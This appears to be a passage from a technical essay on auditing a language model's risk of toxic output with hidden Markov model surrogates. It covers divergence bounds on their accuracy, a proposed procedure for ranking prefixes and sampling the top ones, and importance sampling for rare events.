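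Every HMM carries information about the prefix only through its hidden state, so the mutual information between the prefix and the continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. That is more than enough to distinguish a coach from an employee, and the improved version has the same limit, so the ordinary HMM does not make full use of its capacity.

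The remedy, called Learning to Look Ahead, divides the work. The language model reads the prefix, and a small trained layer turns its internal representation into a probability for each hidden state. An HMM shared by all prefixes then looks ahead from those states:

P(continuation | prefix) = Σ_z P_network(z | prefix) · P_HMM(continuation | z).

Only the second factor has to be tractable, so the recurrences above work unchanged, and the answer is exact for this hybrid. The auditor needs access to the language model's internal representation. Because the network processes each prefix separately, the risk for a prefix may not equal the average of the risks after each possible next token, weighted by the probability of that token, as it would in a single consistent distribution.

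Yidou-Weng and colleagues summarise their detoxification result as a reduction in average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. In their full results, these figures are the probability of a toxic continuation, and 0.254 is the figure for GPT-2 without steering. The ordinary HMM had already reached 0.016, so a surrogate that predicts the next token far better steers almost identically. This again shows that steering results are weak evidence of a surrogate's accuracy.

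### What the divergence allows

The perplexity figures also limit how closely the ordinary HMM can match the language model. On text drawn from the language model, the logarithm of the ratio between two surrogates' perplexities equals the difference in their per-token Kullback–Leibler divergences from the language model. A 10–15% reduction in perplexity therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.105–0.163 nats per token. The improved surrogate's divergence can't be negative, so the ordinary HMM's is at least that large.

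The KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' divergences. Yidou-Weng and colleagues cut 32-token texts at a random point, so their continuations average about 16 tokens. Over that length, the ordinary HMM is at least 1.7–2.6 nats from GPT-2 large. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance, √(KL / 2), reaches 1 at 2 nats and gives no information from there on, because the distance can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when the surrogate's perplexity is 6.4% above the language model's for a 32-token continuation, or 0.4% above for a 500-token answer.

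The limit is sharper for a single event, because the divergence between the two models' yes-or-no distributions for it can't exceed the divergence between the models. If the surrogate gives a slur a probability of 0.1% and the divergence between the models is 2 nats, the language model's true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 39%.

These are worst cases, and the surrogate may be much closer to the language model on the event the auditor cares about. But a perplexity score doesn't show whether it is, and the experiments described above don't compare a surrogate's probability for an event with how often the event occurs in the language model's samples.

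The gap between surrogate and model would disappear if the circuit were part of the language model. Scribner and colleagues mention work by Grivas and co-workers (2026) on circuits for multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens at once, and suggest using an HMM as the output layer. If the system drew its text directly from that layer, exact queries about the next few tokens would describe the system itself. Queries beyond those tokens would again require summing over too many continuations.

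### Ranking prefixes and checking the top ones

A surrogate could still help an auditor decide where to look. Ranking requires only that riskier prefixes tend to get higher scores, so a surrogate that overstates every risk by a factor of three still ranks them perfectly. The experiments above do not test the procedure proposed below.

1. Collect prefixes from real use, say 100,000, and fit the surrogate to the language model's continuations of similar prefixes, with the sampling settings that the deployed system uses.
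2. Compute the probability of the event for every prefix and sort them.
3. Draw 1,000 continuations from the language model itself for each of the top 1,000 prefixes, and report the observed frequencies.
4. Draw one continuation for each of 3,000 random prefixes from the rest. If the event never occurs, the average risk among the rest is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Sampling 1,000 continuations for each of the roughly 1,000 prefixes selected with the circuit takes about a million continuations, whereas doing the same for all 100,000 or so prefixes would take about 100 million. The reported frequencies come from the language model, so a poorly fitted circuit can waste samples but can't distort the frequencies. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error for a prefix with a true risk of 8.8% is 0.9 percentage points. The procedure finds prefixes with a substantial risk but can easily miss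 an event with a risk of 0.1%.

The HMM's weak response to context can also make its risk ranking unreliable. In the two-state example, suppose one prefix really leads to state A and another to state B, but the HMM considers both states equally likely after each prefix. Both prefixes then get a risk of 0.048 and tie in the ranking, although one is 13 times as dangerous as the other. The Learning to Look Ahead surrogate should be better at telling such prefixes apart.

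A test of the proposal should also include a simpler method that spreads the same million continuations evenly, ten per prefix. A prefix with a risk of 8.8% would then have a 60% chance of showing the event at least once. The surrogate is worth using only if its top 1,000 prefixes include more of the truly risky ones than this method finds.

For rarer events, the auditor could use importance sampling, drawing the samples from the steered model. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes the necessary weights in the context of training models to reason. During training, it uses Ctrl-G to make a model write phrases such as "working backwards", and it weights each text by its probability under the unsteered model divided by its probability under the steered one. If every steered text contains the event, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the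 event's probability under the language model. The auditor needs the language model's token probabilities for this, but not its parameters.

With a perfect surrogate, every text would have the same weight, equal to the probability the auditor wants to estimate. The spread of the weights therefore measures how good the surrogate is for that event. In the training experiments, a large share of the weights were below 10⁻⁷, and texts with weights below 10⁻⁶ often contained meaningless fragments. If a few texts have most of the total weight, the estimate is unreliable, which is a reason to draw more samples or fit a better surrogate.
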